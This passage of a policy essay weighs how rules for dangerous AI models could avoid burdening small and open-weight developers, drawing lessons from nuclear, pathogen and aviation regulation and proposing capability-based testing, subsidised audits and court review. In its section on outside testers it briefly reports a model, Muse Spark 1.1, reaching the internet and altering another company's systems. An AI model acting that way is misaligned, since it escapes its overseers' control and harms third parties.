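A company with a new commercial design gets no such leniency. NuScale Power, which grew out of research at Oregon State University, began talking to the NRC in April 2008. Testifying to Congress for the company, McGough (2014) said that uncertainty about the licensing process and how long it would take was one of NuScale's greatest remaining risks. NuScale applied on the last day of 2016, and the NRC finished its safety review in August 2020 and certified the design in early 2023. Fortune (2023) reported that it was the seventh design cleared in the United States and that the other six were all large conventional reactors.

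NuScale said it had spent more than $500 million and two million working hours developing the information for its application. According to Global Construction Review, the application had more than 12,000 pages, plus two million pages of supporting information. No university spin-off could pay for that alone, and NuScale had backing from Fluor, a large engineering company.

The regulator's fees are a small part of a sum like the $500 million NuScale spent, which Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* presents as a sign of how demanding the approval process is. The NRC charges for its staff's time, and six design certifications took between 108,000 and 257,104 staff hours each. The average of 179,395 hours would cost about $57 million at the 2024 rate of $317 an hour, or roughly a ninth of what NuScale spent.

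*Counting the Costs on Advanced Reactor Reviews* (Bradford, 2015) gave a similar range of $50–75 million for large reactors. Bradford, an NRC official, argued that most of the remaining cost is for designing and testing the reactor. She cited a small-reactor company that had invested about $300 million, of which only $4 million went on NRC fees. But the company hadn't yet applied for certification, so most of its fees were still to come, which weakens the example.

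It is harder to say how much of the $500 million NuScale would have spent without a regulator. Any sensible customer would want tests of the emergency cooling system, but probably not two million pages of documents. Some of the extra work was clearly useful. According to the NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022), NuScale applied before it had finished designing the pipes or testing an important cooling valve, then changed the design several times during the review. The review also examined whether emergency cooling could accidentally restart the chain reaction. The NRC was assessing its own work and had a reason to stress the applicant's failings, but people want a regulator to find problems like these. IEER (2023), a research group critical of the design, thought serious safety concerns remained.

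Hourly fees are hardest on applicants with unusual designs. Rod Adams, whose small-reactor company had closed, pointed out in a comment on Bradford's post that the NRC's staff knew conventional reactors well but would need lessons about other types. The applicant would pay for those lessons, at about $5,600 an hour for a class of 20. Congress tried to lower review costs with the ADVANCE Act of 2024.

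Licensing doesn't explain why NuScale's first plant was never built. The company and a group of Utah utilities cancelled the project in November 2023, after the NRC had certified the design, because the expected cost had risen and too few utilities had signed up for the power. They gave up even though the federal government had offered $1.355 billion over ten years, according to Atomic Insights' *Why did the Carbon Free Power Project get cancelled?*

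Nuclear power would have few small companies even without licenses, because a plant costs billions. Training a frontier model is also too expensive for most companies, but a start-up can download a finished model and adapt it for $200,000. Small companies have no equivalent way to enter the nuclear industry, so its history is poor evidence of what licensing would do to small developers who depend on open weights.

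### Counting plutonium

Nuclear controls have worked much better on materials than on knowledge. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and producing either takes large plants that are hard to hide. International inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and they weigh stocks, seal containers and compare records to make sure none is missing. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine countries have them now, and no terrorist group is known to have any. Alliances, treaties and the expense of a weapons programme also helped limit their spread.

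The comparison with nuclear controls works fairly well before a model is trained, but hardly at all once its weights are public. Inspectors could count the chips used for training, since these are expensive physical objects that only a few companies can make. But copying a model's weights, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves the original intact, and anyone who has the weights can make a thousand more copies for almost nothing. The weights of Kimi K3 would fit on a pocket-sized hard drive.

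Even if the most powerful AI systems become as dangerous as nuclear materials, which Amodei thinks is possible, officials couldn't control published weights the way they control plutonium.

### The select-agent rules

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to a white supremacist group, used a forged letterhead to order plague bacteria from a microbe supplier. No law prohibited him from having them, so he eventually pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Morse (2015), who helped plan the response at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), describes the case in *Pathogen Security*. Congress ordered a list of the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before sending or receiving one.

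In 2001, a laboratory that only stored a select agent didn't have to register. When someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and politicians that year, causing 22 infections and five deaths, the CDC couldn't give the FBI a complete list of laboratories that had anthrax. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required any laboratory with a select agent to register, secure the agent and accept inspections. The government also checked the background of everyone with access. By the end of 2012, more than 400 facilities were registered and about 13,000 people were approved.

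A hospital laboratory that finds anthrax in a patient's sample needn't register if it reports the discovery and promptly destroys the sample or sends it to a registered laboratory. Weakened strains of some pathogens are exempt too. But a small research group that wants to keep a listed pathogen has the same basic duties as a large one.

The criminal penalties also applied to people with no plans to hurt anyone. Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut, kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. According to Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?*, he faced prison and large fines, and ended up with a record that could keep him out of the military.

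It is hard to tell whether the rules have prevented an attack. The United States has had no similar attack since the 2001 anthrax letters, but such attacks were very rare before then as well. The FBI concluded that the letters came from an Army scientist who worked with anthrax legally, although a National Academies panel later found the scientific evidence inconclusive. If the FBI was right, the attacker was the kind of person a registration system is meant to approve. Morse also notes doubts that the rules would stop a trained microbiologist from finding many of these pathogens in nature.

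### Research output per dollar

In 2010 Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a study of how the 2001 and 2002 laws had affected research. They compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after 2002. Their control was a common bacterium that wasn't on the list. They also counted authors, newcomers to the field and collaborations between organisations.

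The field grew on all of these measures. But each paper cost far more, as CIDRAP's *NEWS SCAN* (2010) reported.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| Unlisted bacterium | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

An anthrax paper took $59,000 of funding before 2002 and $333,000 afterwards. Discover's *Study* reported no change in the figures for the unlisted bacterium, but Morse gives a fall from 26 papers to 17 for the same amount of funding. That fall makes the rules look less costly, because it suggests that research was getting more expensive even where they didn't apply. If costs would have risen by half anyway, the increase specific to select agents is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

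Even that is probably too much to blame on the rules, and Morse warns against doing so. The government spent heavily on biodefence after 2001, and some of the money went on buildings and equipment. A field that suddenly has much more money usually produces fewer papers per dollar. But Casman said the researchers she spoke to all complained about paperwork, so the rules very likely explain part of the increase.

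The figures also don't show what happened to individual laboratories. If a small university group gave up its anthrax collection and a large institute hired twice as many people, the field would still have grown. The field did grow, but the government was paying much of the extra cost at the time. An AI licensing law without such funding could be considerably harder on small developers.

### The bird flu papers

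The select-agent rules control organisms, but not what scientists publish about them. In 2011 two teams, in Rotterdam and at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, announced that they had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work. The researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

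The full details were supposed to go only to scientists and health officials who needed them. But nobody had a workable system for choosing those people or for stopping them from passing the details on. In March 2012 the board approved revised versions of both papers, the Wisconsin one unanimously and the Rotterdam one by 12 votes to 6. Both had appeared in full by the end of June. The Dutch government had made the Rotterdam team apply for an export license before sending its paper to the journal.

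The warnings delayed the papers by several months and affected funding for longer. Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research* describes new US policies on risky pathogen research that came out in February 2013, a month after the pause ended.

An open-weight developer that wants to share a model only with trusted researchers has the same distribution problem as the flu scientists. Meta's first Llama model leaked after Meta shared it this way. Anthropic avoided the problem when it restricted Mythos Preview, because its partners used the model on Anthropic's servers and never received the weights.

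### Pathogen policy in 2026

US policy on this research changed again on 20 July 2026. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which broadly means work that makes a pathogen more dangerous and could seriously harm society. A new independent body must review any project that might fall into this category, normally within 90 days. An institution that supports such projects needs its own review panel of at least five experts with no conflicts of interest. If it breaks the rules, it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The select-agent rules still apply.

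Earlier policies relied heavily on lists of pathogens. Under the new one, scientists must judge the risk of each project, so it also covers dangerous organisms that nobody has thought to list. But a list is easy to check, whereas a scientist now has to decide whether experts would see a "non-trivial likelihood" of a harmful result and put the answer in writing.

In *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, calls the policy "a single, clear standard". Scientists quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* found it vague. One of them, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, has long wanted stricter controls, but thought agencies could apply this policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function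 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology said the government should pay for safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

A large university already has biosafety staff and lawyers to deal with this. A college with three microbiologists would have to recruit outsiders to fill the panel. The policy is also unclear about whether such a college needs one. One passage requires a panel only where research has the potential to be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with any federal life-science funding.

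The burden also depends on who pays for the research. A poorly funded university laboratory that relies on federal money must follow the government's checks. The government only encourages a wealthy company that takes no federal money to adopt similar checks for the same experiments, although it is considering rules for private research.

The slow start has also delayed research. In 2025 the government suspended funding for work that might be covered, and the NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspension in place until the review body and detailed guidance exist. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of rule changes with entries up to mid-November 2026, still described this research as paused. A doctoral student whose project stopped in mid-2025 had by then lost well over a year.

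A separate policy on synthetic DNA is much easier on small laboratories. As *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* explains, the select-agent rules don't cover some risky genetic material, so the government wants suppliers to screen orders. From July 2027, scientists with NIH funding will have to buy from suppliers that follow the policy. A small laboratory only has to choose a compliant supplier, which does most of the screening work. The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* urges Congress to include them.

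### How the FAA certifies an aircraft

Before an airline can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, the manufacturer needs a type certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The manufacturer and the FAA agree on which safety requirements apply, then on the tests and calculations that will show whether the aircraft meets them. The FAA examines the results and takes part in test flights before it issues the certificate. It also approves the factory and each aircraft, and can later order repairs or ground every aircraft of that type.

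Under aviation safety rules, a failure that would probably destroy an airliner must be expected less than about once in a billion flight hours. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no crash of an American passenger airliner killed more than one person, though pilot training and air traffic control also contributed to this record.

*Certified Safe (2024)* proposes a similar process for AI. A developer would need permission before training a model above a computing threshold, would agree on requirements with the regulator during training, and would have to pass the resulting tests before release. The main obstacles listed in the proposal include writing a complete set of requirements and inventing experiments that reliably show whether a model meets them. Aircraft certification depends on both, so an AI version would initially be much weaker.

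Certifying a new kind of aircraft takes years, and companies building electric air taxis have found the process especially slow. *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification* (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would speed it up. A manufacturer can survive a long wait if the aircraft then sells for decades, as Boeing's 737 has. An AI model may be out of date within months, so even a one-year review could use up most of its commercial life.

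In his essay proposing an FAA for AI, Amodei writes that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he worries that AI could overwhelm the regulators with new candidates. He thinks AI models themselves need a stricter approach because they are more dangerous, but their regulator could be overwhelmed in the same way.

### Lighter rules for small aircraft

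An American can fly a single-seat ultralight weighing less than 254 pounds without a pilot's license or design approval. Someone who builds most of an aircraft at home doesn't need a type certificate, but the aircraft must pass an inspection and complete a period of test flights, and it can't carry paying passengers. Since 2004, makers of light-sport aircraft have been able to declare for themselves that a design meets standards agreed by an industry committee.

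The FAA expanded the light-sport category in July 2025. The old rules generally limited these aircraft to 1,320 pounds and two seats. The new rules have no fixed weight limit and allow four seats and electric motors. They mainly limit stall speed, the slowest speed at which the wings can hold the aircraft up, because an aircraft that can land slowly is less likely to kill people in a crash. Manufacturers have been able to use the new rules since July 2026.

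Lighter rules mean more accidents. In 2011 home-built aircraft, which face lighter rules, made up about 10% of the American private fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents. Governments accept this largely because the people most at risk are on board and chose to fly. Small aircraft get lighter rules because they do less damage, but a small AI developer's low revenue doesn't guarantee that its model will do less damage. The model may be as harmless to others as an ultralight, or it may be so good at hacking that it can hurt strangers as badly as a large company's model.

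The history of small aircraft suggests that product liability, which Sacks prefers to a regulator, can also hurt manufacturers. American manufacturers delivered about 17,800 private aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits over aircraft they had sold decades earlier, and Cessna stopped making small piston aircraft in 1986. It started again after Congress banned most lawsuits over small aircraft more than 18 years old. Recessions and fuel prices also hurt sales, so liability can't explain the whole decline. But an open-weight developer could easily face similar lawsuits over a model that other people have been modifying for years.

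### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it authorises some manufacturers' employees to approve work on its behalf. Boeing has many such employees. For the 737 MAX, the FAA eventually gave them most of the certification work, including the part that covered MCAS, new flight-control software.

MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. During development, Boeing made the software much more powerful without ensuring that the FAA's experts understood the change. Boeing also assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false activation within seconds, so it didn't class a false activation as catastrophic. The one-in-a-billion standard therefore didn't apply, and Boeing let MCAS depend on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, bad sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, and both crashed, killing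 346 people.

Boeing and other manufacturers had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress expanded it in a law that President Trump signed about three weeks before the first crash. In a 2016 survey that congressional investigators later obtained, 39% of responding Boeing employees who approved work for the FAA reported undue pressure.

This comes closer to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for regulatory capture than anything in the AI labs' lobbying record. An industry asked for looser supervision, got it, and the public was less safe. But delegation wasn't the only cause. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that deception might have defeated stricter supervision too. This was also weak capture, since passengers were still much safer with the FAA than without it. In 2020 Congress tightened control over the manufacturers' employees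 and kept the certification system.

Delegation gives large manufacturers an advantage over new ones. A start-up with its first aircraft usually has no authorised employees and must wait for FAA staff, while Boeing can approve much of its own work. Boeing also avoided some modern requirements that a completely new airliner would have had to meet, because the FAA approved the MAX in 2017 as a new version of an aircraft it had first certified in 1967.

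Amodei's proposal would let private organisations test AI models if the government authorises and inspects the testers. An outside tester should be more independent than a Boeing employee checking Boeing's work. But if developers choose and pay their testers, a tester that fails an important model may lose its best customer.

### How the three systems compare

| | Nuclear | Pathogens | Aviation |
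|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chokepoint | Plutonium, enriched uranium, reactors | Stored samples, laboratories, DNA suppliers | Aircraft and factories |
| Test for danger | Measured amounts of material; long reviews of new designs | A list of select agents; a risk judgement for federal funding | Detailed standards, some of them numerical |
| Help for small organisations | Lighter regulation and fee exemptions for universities | Exemptions for hospital laboratories and weakened strains | Several lighter categories |
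| Regulator | NRC, separate from the industry's promoters since 1975 | CDC and Department of Agriculture, which run laboratories themselves | FAA, with help from manufacturers' employees |

A clear test is most valuable to people who can't afford a lawyer. Someone building an ultralight can weigh it to find out whether the lighter rules apply. The computing thresholds in AI laws are nearly as easy to check, but they predict harm less well than an aircraft's weight does. The new pathogen policy relies on a judgement of risk, which tracks the danger more closely but leaves a small laboratory unsure whether its work is covered. Until AI regulators have better tests, they will have to choose between rules that are easy to check and rules that track the danger closely.

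Physical chokepoints also determine how much rules have to burden small organisations. Because inspectors can guard plutonium, governments don't need to license every physicist. They can ask a handful of DNA suppliers to screen orders and leave most customers alone. Once a model's weights are public, no supplier can screen the users, so a government that still wanted control would have to regulate the users themselves, most of whom are harmless.

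Congress has had to correct a regulator's lack of independence more than once. The AEC both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the agency, and the NRC took over regulation in 1975. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation until 1996. The CDC regulates select agents but also uses them, and in 2014 one of its own laboratories may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax. The Department of Agriculture now inspects the CDC's laboratories.

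Separating a regulator from its industry doesn't protect it from politicians. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he fired one of its commissioners. The main AI bills of late 2026 would place their new regulator in the Commerce Department, which exists to promote American business. In June 2026 the department ordered Anthropic to cut off its foreign users. An AI regulator there could come under pressure from both the industry and the White House, and a small developer would have little influence with either.

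## Can rules control dangerous models without shutting out small developers?

Rules can control dangerous models without shutting out most small developers, because most small developers don't make dangerous models. The hard case is a small developer whose model is as dangerous as an incumbent's. Lawmakers can make the rules cheaper, faster and fairer for that developer, but if the danger is real, an effective rule will still stop it from publishing the weights.

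### Checking the danger claim

A developer that calls its own model dangerous may be warning the public, advertising, or both. Before a government restricts anyone, it can have a public institute or an outside company test the claim, as AISI did with Mythos Preview. Testing makes an exaggerated claim less likely to lead to a rule that covers small developers, and it gives those with safe models evidence that cautious customers will accept.

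Evaluators would need a legal right to test closed models, since AISI lost early access to one in September. They would also need access to open-weight models before release, because testing them afterwards can't prevent harm.

Outside testers can be wrong too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people", and its *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* adds that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what testers want to know. Testers can also cause accidents. According to Tech Policy Press, an outside company testing Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 misconfigured its systems, and the model got onto the internet and altered another company's internal systems. But a developer's own tests can have all these faults, and nobody outside would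 know. Requiring two independent results before the government blocks a release would be a sensible precaution.

Researchers can also check danger claims without a government contract, if companies let them. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes a March 2024 letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a legal safe harbour (protection from penalties) for outside testing of AI. Company promises and Justice Department safeguards already give some protection to people who look for flaws in ordinary software. A criminal could pose as a researcher, so the protection should cover only people who report what they find to the developer first. This may be the least expensive remedy, and it places almost no burden on small developers.

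### Capability triggers and the size exemption

Most current laws decide which models to cover by computing power, revenue or both. A trigger based on tested capability would cover a model because of what it can do. The difference shows up in two of four cases:

| | Exemption for small developers | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Small developer, weak model | Exempt | Exempt |
| Small developer, dangerous model | Exempt | Covered |
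| Large developer, weak model | Covered | Exempt |
| Large developer, dangerous model | Covered | Covered |

A size exemption fails in the second row because, along with thousands of harmless start-ups, it exempts any that trains a model able to help someone make a virus. Small aircraft get lighter rules because they do less damage, but a small company's model may do as much damage as a large company's. It is probably best to base the need for a full test on the model's capability, and to base who pays for the test and how much paperwork follows on the developer's size.

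In practice, a developer near the frontier would run a short standard test before release. A model that scored above a published level would go on to a full test, and only a model that failed the full test would face restrictions. A start-up adapting a model that had already passed would repeat the short test only if it added training on biology or hacking.

The test has to measure the relevant risk. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) describes a Chinese standard under which a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of the questions it should answer. Compliance is easy to check, but officials learn little from it about a model with published weights, because testers have to examine such a model with its refusals removed.

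False alarms are a serious problem. Suppose developers submit 200 models a year and four are dangerous. If the short test catches 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, it will flag about 3.6 dangerous models and 9.8 harmless ones. Nearly three-quarters of the flagged models would be harmless, so a bad score should lead to more testing and never directly to a ban.

A capability trigger may also come too late, because a developer learns how capable a model is only after paying to train it. *Certified Safe* suggests estimating capability at checkpoints during training. A lab that saw worrying biology results halfway through could still change its training data. These forecasts will sometimes be wrong, and a model that looks harmless may become dangerous with more training, as Kimi K3's successor showed for hacking.

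Ball would regulate frontier companies rather than individual models, partly because developers now change a model's weights almost every week. This approach suits OpenAI or Google, whose internal practices matter as much as any single release. It works less well for a small company that unexpectedly trains a dangerous model, since officials might not regard the company as a frontier developer until it had published the weights.

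Exempting a model because it is open has the same flaw as exempting it because its developer is small. Meta plans to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, but Tech Policy Press argues that this is no reason to test the model less rigorously than its closed predecessor.

### Who pays for the tests

If small developers have to take the same test as incumbents, the government can at least pay for it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something similar by waiving its application fee, now more than $4 million, for a small company's first new drug. It includes affiliates' employees when measuring a company's size, which keeps large companies from getting the waiver through a tiny subsidiary.

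The government could test AI models itself or give small developers vouchers to spend with an approved tester. If 20 small developers a year each needed $2 million of testing, the programme would cost $40 million a year. A 0.05% levy on companies' AI revenue would cover it if that revenue totalled $80 billion a year.

Free testing can still be slow, for example if a public institute receives 30 models but only has enough staff to test ten. Vouchers reduce this problem by letting developers have their models tested elsewhere, and the institute could also test small developers' models first. But public money doesn't cover the cost of waiting or of retraining a model that fails.

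### Safe harbours for open weights

In October 2026 the Manhattan Institute proposed a safe harbour meant to produce more American open-weight models. It would protect the leading labs from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. The labs have asked Congress for this protection so they can cooperate on security threats, including the theft and distillation of their models. To get it, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

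The labs' request has some basis. Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust action may deter labs from testing models together or sharing safety information, even when the public would clearly benefit. In return, the public would get regular open releases. American labs currently release open models only occasionally and voluntarily, so a start-up can't plan around the next one. With regular releases, many hosting companies could offer the same model and compete on price.

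The trade would help start-ups that use open models more than small labs that publish them. A small lab could have to compete with a free model from OpenAI. Cooperation against distillation could also go too far. For example, if the leading labs shared a list of blocked customers, a start-up on the list could lose access to all of those labs at once. Congress could reduce that danger by protecting only specific kinds of security cooperation and giving blocked customers a way to appeal.

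Small open-weight labs have more to gain from Ball's proposal to protect developers from lawsuits. He expects any liability system to be close to strict liability for open models, where the developer pays however careful it was, because a lawyer can always point out that a closed model would have been safer. Under his plan, a developer with a safety certificate would be immune from lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

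That would leave some victims without compensation. Ball offers two weaker versions. One protects the developer only when the damage is below a limit, such as $500 million. The other has courts presume that a certified developer took reasonable care, and lets the victim try to prove otherwise. California considered the second version in its bill SB 813, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), but dropped that version. Governor Newsom signed the bill in September. Under the final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. A small lab that passes can use the audit in its defense, which seems a fair compromise while the tests are still unreliable.

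### Competing private regulators

Ball's certificates would come from private organisations. He took this idea largely from law professor Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who first published it in December 2019. In their plan, the government decides what result it wants, such as a very low risk that a model will help terrorists make a biological weapon. It then licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve this result. Every AI developer the law covers must hire one of these regulators, but can choose which and can switch.

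To reduce the risk of biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark propose that the government set a date by which every frontier developer, open or closed, must hire a licensed testing company. A group of experts would decide which companies' tests were good enough and keep checking them. The testers would compete on price and efficiency, while the license would guarantee a minimum quality.

This could suit small developers, because a regulator could specialise in universities or open-weight labs and charge less than one set up to oversee Google. Ball's version is also voluntary, so a developer could stay out and defend itself in court if sued.

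Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge this danger, citing the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and the FAA's poor oversight of Boeing. Ball proposes making each regulator's customers depend on one another. If the government revoked a regulator's license for negligence, every company it had certified would lose its legal protection, so careful companies would avoid a lax regulator. But suddenly losing its certificate could badly hurt a small lab that had done nothing wrong.

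How the regulators earn their money also matters. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) used a mathematical model of the market to compare two ways for a government to reward them. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company they catch gives regulators little reason to keep testing once companies become careful. Suppose good testing tools cost a regulator $1 million a year and it earns $500,000 for each company it catches. In the first year it catches four companies and makes a $1 million profit. The others notice and become more careful, so the next year it catches none and loses $1 million. It stops paying for the tools, and the companies go back to cutting corners.

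Bova and colleagues recommend paying private regulators unless the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. This rewards a regulator for deterring dangerous behaviour as well as for finding it. The scheme works only if the government can do some testing of its own, so private regulators can't replace a public institute like AISI.

Hadfield and Clark also concede that a market with only two or three developers couldn't support several competing regulators. Frontier AI doesn't have many more developers than that, so competing regulators may work better for the larger number of companies that adapt and sell models.

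Parts of the idea are already law. Illinois requires frontier developers to have annual outside audits, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia is studying how to license auditors. California has until January 2028 to set its criteria for officially recognised testers. Companies don't have to hire these testers, but those that do may pay them as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. A second California law, AB 1405, bars anyone not on a state register from doing AI audits, which could discourage a university group that does one audit a year.

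### Courts, published reasons and expiry dates

The June order that took Fable 5 off the market came without a published standard or a hearing. A better law would let officials act fast in an emergency but make them justify the order soon afterwards. Temporary restraining orders in American courts are a model for this. A federal judge can issue one without hearing the other side, but it normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it.

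An AI law could give officials the same 14 days to stop a release. They would then have to persuade a judge that the model met the law's definition of danger. If they succeeded, the order would last six months, and they would have to prove their case again to renew it. A small lab with no contacts in Washington would benefit most, because it could read the officials' reasons and answer them.

A judge can appoint experts to help with the biology. Because criminals could learn from published reasons which model to look for, the judge can read the sensitive details in private and publish the standard, the score and the conclusion. The cost of going to court is harder to deal with. An existing federal law makes the government pay some small organisations' legal costs when its position wasn't reasonable, but an AI lab with tens of millions in revenue may well be too rich to qualify. Congress could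 raise the wealth limit for these cases.

Review deadlines also need care. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 law gave the FDA only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962. Before that change, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. Adapting Khan's idea of a limited extension, so that a judge grants it, would be safer than automatic approval when a deadline passes.

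An expiry date on the whole law would push Congress to check whether the danger was still real, but the law could lapse because Congress failed to act. In July 2023 Congress let the security rules for high-risk chemical plants lapse, although there was little sign that the danger had passed. It would be safer to give each order an expiry date and require Congress to review the law on a schedule.

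### Choosing who gets early access

Some developers share a powerful model with a limited group before releasing it more widely. Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview, and under the June executive order developers and officials choose the group together. Both arrangements favour organisations that the people choosing already know.

A public research agency could choose some of the users instead, through a panel of scientists with no financial interest in the developer or its rivals. The agency might reserve a fifth of the places for academics, independent researchers and small companies that maintain important software. It would publish its criteria, hold a lottery if too many applicants qualified, and let rejected applicants appeal. Limiting early access to 60 days would keep a large contractor from gaining a lasting advantage over its small competitors.

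The Centre for Future Generations proposes extending access to models in stages as evidence of their safety accumulates, with government AI institutes helping to define the risk thresholds and tests. If a developer then cited safety to keep a model restricted for commercial reasons, the public would know that the model had passed the tests.

Giving more people a model's weights makes a leak more likely. Most researchers can work on the developer's servers without receiving the weights, but some need to study the weights themselves. The US Census Bureau handles a similar problem by letting approved researchers analyse confidential data in secure facilities. Secure facilities for studying model weights would be inconvenient and fairly expensive, but a doctoral student could use one without working for a frontier lab.

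### Controls outside the model

Some dangers are easier to stop after a model has given its advice. Someone who wants to build a virus from instructions will usually need to order DNA. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. These checks work whether the advice came from a closed model, an open one or a textbook, and they put no burden on AI developers.

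Screening isn't perfect. In 2025 researchers led by Bruce Wittmann at Microsoft reported that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. A software update caught most of the redesigned versions, but not all. A criminal could also avoid screening by finding a supplier that doesn't screen, buying a machine that makes DNA, or growing a pathogen found in nature. A law covering every supplier and machine maker would close the largest gap in the American policy due in 2027. It would also burden small DNA companies, although non-profit groups offer free screening software.

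Faster software updates can similarly reduce the harm from hacking. In 2021 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to fix newly listed flaws within two weeks if attackers were already using them. A small hospital would need money and staff to meet that deadline. The July letter that Microsoft published argues that defenders need open models to find flaws. If so, restricting those models could slow repairs.

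Governments should pay for these measures now, whatever they decide about releases, because the measures take time to set up and open models aren't far behind closed ones at hacking. These measures also help if the dangerous model comes from abroad, unlike a national release rule.

### A $50 million lab fails a biology test

Suppose an open-weight lab has $50 million in yearly revenue, spends $5 million a month and plans to publish a new model in three weeks. The short test flags the model, so testers remove its refusals and run a $2 million trial. They ask 100 trained biologists to attempt harmless tasks that require the same skills as making a dangerous virus. Everyone can use the internet and the best existing open models, and half can also use the new model. Of the 50 people with the new model, 30 succeed, compared with 15 of the 50 without it. If the model made no difference, the chance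 of a gap this large would be roughly three in a thousand.

A law that exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue would let the lab publish the model anyway. A law triggered by the model's capabilities applies to the lab regardless of its revenue. Public funding pays for the trial, which would otherwise cost 4% of the lab's yearly revenue. A second tester then repeats the trial, so the outcome doesn't depend on one mistake or a rival's accusation. If the process takes six weeks, the lab spends another $7.5 million on salaries and computing while it waits, and none of these measures reimburses it for that.

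Suppose the second trial confirms the first. Officials block the release for 14 days and go to court, where the lab can question how the testers chose the tasks and participants. The judge finds the evidence convincing and extends the order for six months. The lab might try to hire a more lenient private regulator, so the law should make the failed result still apply if the lab switches. The lab can't get a safety certificate, and publishing the model anyway could count as reckless, in which case it would lose Ball's protection from lawsuits. The Manhattan Institute's trade wouldn't help the lab either, because it also requires a model to pass a risk evaluation before release.

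The lab can still sell access through its own servers, with filters on biology questions, and let approved researchers study the weights in a secure facility. It will probably lose customers that need to run the model on their own machines, such as hospitals. It could also remove the dangerous biology from its training data and retrain the model, but that might cost nearly as much as the original training.

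An incumbent whose closed model failed the same test could add a filter and perhaps start selling within weeks. That remedy doesn't work for published weights, so even a carefully written rule favours closed-model companies after a failure. The danger justifies the lab's disadvantage if the trials are right. The hearing and the expiry date matter because the trials could be wrong, in which case the lab would have lost months for no reason.

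Suppose a Chinese lab then publishes an equally capable model in the fourth month. When officials ask to renew the order, a new trial would give both groups that model, and access to the American lab's model might add nothing. If so, the order should end, but the danger would remain, and DNA screening would be one of the few defences left.

### Questions for a legislator

A legislator could test any proposed control against the four steps of the charge.

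1. **Does the danger claim go beyond the evidence?** Who has tested the model besides its developer and the developer's competitors? Did they compare it with what people can already download? What result would have shown the claim to be false?
2. **Is the danger claim driving the policy?** Who wrote the definition of a dangerous model, and who supplied the test? Can the public read the companies' suggested changes? Would officials still want this rule if the company that asked for it opposed it?
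3. **Does the rule burden small or open developers more?** Can a developer comply after it has published the weights? Who pays for the test, and how long can it delay a release? What happens to the start-ups that build on a model if its developer can't publish the next version?
4. **Is that burden greater than the risk justifies?** Would the rule still prevent harm if a foreign lab published a similar model next month? Could DNA screening or faster updates prevent as much harm for less? When does each order expire, and what must officials prove to renew it?
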